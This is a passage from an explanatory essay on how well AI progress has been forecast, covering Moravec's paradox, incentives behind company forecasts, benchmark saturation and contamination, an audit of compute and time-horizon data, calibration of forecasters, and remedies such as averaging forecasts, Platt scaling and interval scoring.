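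Moravec's observation is a poor rule for prediction, however. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it, and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* lists tasks that break the pattern. Adding single digits and drawing simple shapes are easy for both people and computers, while finding the shortest route through many cities and forecasting world politics are hard for both. People forget such cases because they are unsurprising.

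Cotra's results for 2026 partly fit Moravec's pattern, with mathematics far ahead of logistics. Games fit it less well. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June the newer Fable finished a similar game in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not very far from what a ten-year-old would need.

She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. How easy a task is to specify may be a better guide to its difficulty for AI than how hard humans find it, since developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. An olympiad problem has a clear answer, but there is no such test for a good birthday party, whose organiser must also deal with guests who don't reply.

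### Incentives and selective memory

A company that predicts powerful AI within a few years can use the forecast to attract investors and staff, whether or not it comes true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the companies spending the most on AI are often the ones that give the earliest dates. Their spending is therefore not independent evidence for their forecasts. They may also be spending because they fear what would happen if a competitor got there first. The review warns that investors in AI could move the odds in small prediction markets, where few people bet on distant events.

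People with an incentive to exaggerate can still be right. In Todd's review, the heads of AI companies were the main exception to the tendency to guess too low, so anyone who ignored them because of their interests would have done worse. But they have also guessed too high, as Dario Amodei probably did on the share of code that AI would write.

Company forecasts are also hard to judge because they can change the outcome. Gordon Moore's prediction of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip became, in his own words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every manufacturer knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. A confident forecast about AI might similarly attract investment that makes it come true.

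People also misremember past forecasts. Writers still repeat the quotation that Minsky denied, but few mention the 1972 poll in which most researchers expected a long wait. Accurate forecasts attract even less attention. Asterisk reports that experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school history essays by about 2023, and that any errors in their forecasts were small. The article's writer was less impressed by the 2022 survey.

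The State of AI Report, an annual review, also has an ordinary record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the following edition grades. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% with half marks for the partial ones. Whether this is good depends on how unlikely the predictions were, and the summary figures don't include probabilities. The report also grades predictions it chose itself.

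### The shifting standard

Once a machine can do something, people often stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. This habit, sometimes called the AI effect, can lead people to disagree about whether the same result made a forecast come true. Early researchers treated playing chess well as a sign of thought, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, many people decided that chess did not require thought.

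Readers can disagree about whether a forecast has come true even when it is written down. Cotra had given a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. During the summer, AI systems resolved more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software confirmed the results. Cotra decided that the systems had beaten her forecast. Several people replied that the systems could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She still considers the forecast beaten in spirit because she had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, but she admits that on a strict reading it may not come true even by December.

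Changing the standard is sometimes reasonable. Researchers choose a test because they think it indicates some wider ability, and if a machine passes without that ability, they chose badly. François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where memorised answers wouldn't help. By February 2026 two leading models had scored roughly 70% and 85% on a harder version. The RAND review says it is unclear whether the models reason better or have become better at that kind of puzzle. It also notes that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

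Changing the standard after an AI passes a test is unfair if the same person would have accepted the test beforehand. Carlini's solution is to have people commit to testable predictions. No result could disprove "AIs can never reason," but a machine's win has already disproved "an AI system will never beat a human at Go."

### What faulty tests do to a trend

Forecasters who extend a trend in benchmark scores also depend on the benchmark itself. A benchmark stops measuring progress when the best models approach full marks. By 2024 many leading models scored in the high 80s on MMLU, so a chart of their scores would suggest that progress had almost stopped. Leaked questions make progress look faster than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that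 it may have seen the questions in training. A forecaster who knows about both problems still can't tell which way to correct the trend.

Developers can influence the figures as well. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking, and it differed considerably from the one the company released. RAND also reports that outside evaluators often get lower scores than developers do. (Its review has a weakness of its own, since language models wrote most of the first draft, though the researchers say they checked every reference.)

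In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support his planned analysis, so he audited the data instead. To relate ability to training compute, a forecaster needs measures of both for the same models. Of the 62 models on his list, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026. All 35 downloadable models had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon.

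Most of the measurements also came from one place. METR supplied 52 of the 71 in the audit, or 73.2%. To find the effective number of sources, Costa squares each source's share, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total:

1 / 0.542 = 1.85

METR alone accounts for 0.536 of the 0.542. The list has 16 sources but only about as much variety as a list of two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks share some hidden fault, the other measurements are too few to reveal it.

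A new version of a test can also change the measured trend. Costa compared seven models' results on the old and new versions of METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so 32-fold growth on the old version would be about 65-fold on the new. The slope of this relationship on a log scale, 1.206, roughly accounts for METR's revision of the doubling time since 2024. Dividing the old estimate of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, and METR got 89. Joining the two series without adjusting them would therefore make progress appear to speed up when only the test had changed. With only seven models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

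Whether the differences between models are larger on MMLU-Pro than on its easier predecessor, MMLU, depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or log odds. Among six models tested on both, the differences were nearly a third larger on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, but about the same in log odds. Costa estimates that detecting even a 10% change in scale would take 23 to 31 models tested on both.

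The audit is one person's preprint about a selected list, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. The problem is still real, and forecasters sometimes revise even their estimate of the starting point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* marks the scenario's forecast of AI's help with research as behind schedule, mainly because the AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

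### Whether forecasts really keep being wrong

Forecasters who miss often may be biased, or they may be unbiased but overconfident. The percentiles at which results fall in their forecasts can distinguish the two. The first row of the table shows what calibration requires, and the other rows are invented examples.

| Forecaster | Below 10th percentile | 10th to 50th | 50th to 90th | Above 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
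| Well calibrated | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Ranges too narrow | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Guesses too low | 2% | 18% | 45% | 35% |

The benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 seem to fit the last row of the table. Scores on MATH and MMLU in the first Hypermind contest, and all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, were higher than forecasters expected. These results are related, but the repeated miss by Hypermind's forecasters on MMLU is hard to attribute to chance.

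The pattern is weaker in later forecasts and on other subjects. Steinhardt's small errors in 2023 went in opposite directions, and AI Futures Project describes the combined forecast for 2025 as about right on benchmarks.

In a study of 69 Metaculus questions, which Open Philanthropy (2023) also published, Prieto found errors in both directions and no overall bias, but signs of overconfidence. When a forecast was too high, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, whereas a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many results between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th. Prieto did not think any of the biggest misses came from a record set just before the deadline, as Minerva's was. Most of the questions closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about forecasters today.

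Nobody can draw up such a table for dates of human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the assumptions in Cotra's 2020 report mostly held up better than those of its critics, but that its main date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. That judgement rests on current evidence and opinion, since nobody can score the forecast yet.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

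Combining forecasts has the best support. Suppose Anna gives an event a 90% chance, Ben gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance between each forecast and the average. In any group, the average forecast never scores worse than the members do on average, and the improvement grows as their forecasts spread further apart. In the 2022 tournament, medians were clearly more accurate than individual forecasts.

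Larger crowds may not make forecasts much more accurate. Open Philanthropy found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on a question, though every question had at least 25. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. The superforecasters' combined probability that an AI would win gold at the olympiad was only 2.3%.

A forecaster with a long record can also correct their probabilities mathematically. Platt scaling converts each probability to log odds, multiplies it by one number and adds another, both fitted to past results. The multiplier is below 1 if the forecaster is usually overconfident. A multiplier of 0.7 with nothing added turns 95% into 89%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws mostly on Metaculus contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, reports that Platt scaling improved the systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.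 The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. People who forecast AI have far fewer results to fit, and a correction based on the misses of 2021 would be wrong if they have already raised their expectations.

Extending the trend beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so it is a sensible starting point. It fails when a test is too new to have a trend or too close to solved to show one. Listing possible improvements helped Steinhardt's forecasts after Minerva, but that is one person's success on two benchmarks.

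Scoring rules for forecasts need to penalize wide ranges, since otherwise a range of 0% to 100% would always score best. One standard rule for a 90% range gives penalty points equal to the range's width, plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The example uses numbers close to those for MATH in 2021.

| Range given | Penalty if the score is 13% | Penalty if the score is 50% |
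|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 15 | 615 |
| 5% to 60% | 55 | 55 |

A forecaster who gives the wider range loses 40 more points in the first case and 560 fewer in the second. If these were the only two possible results, the wider range would be the better choice for anyone who gave the higher score more than about a 7% chance. Scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump, as they had on LAMBADA, so it was reasonable to give the higher MATH score a chance of that size.
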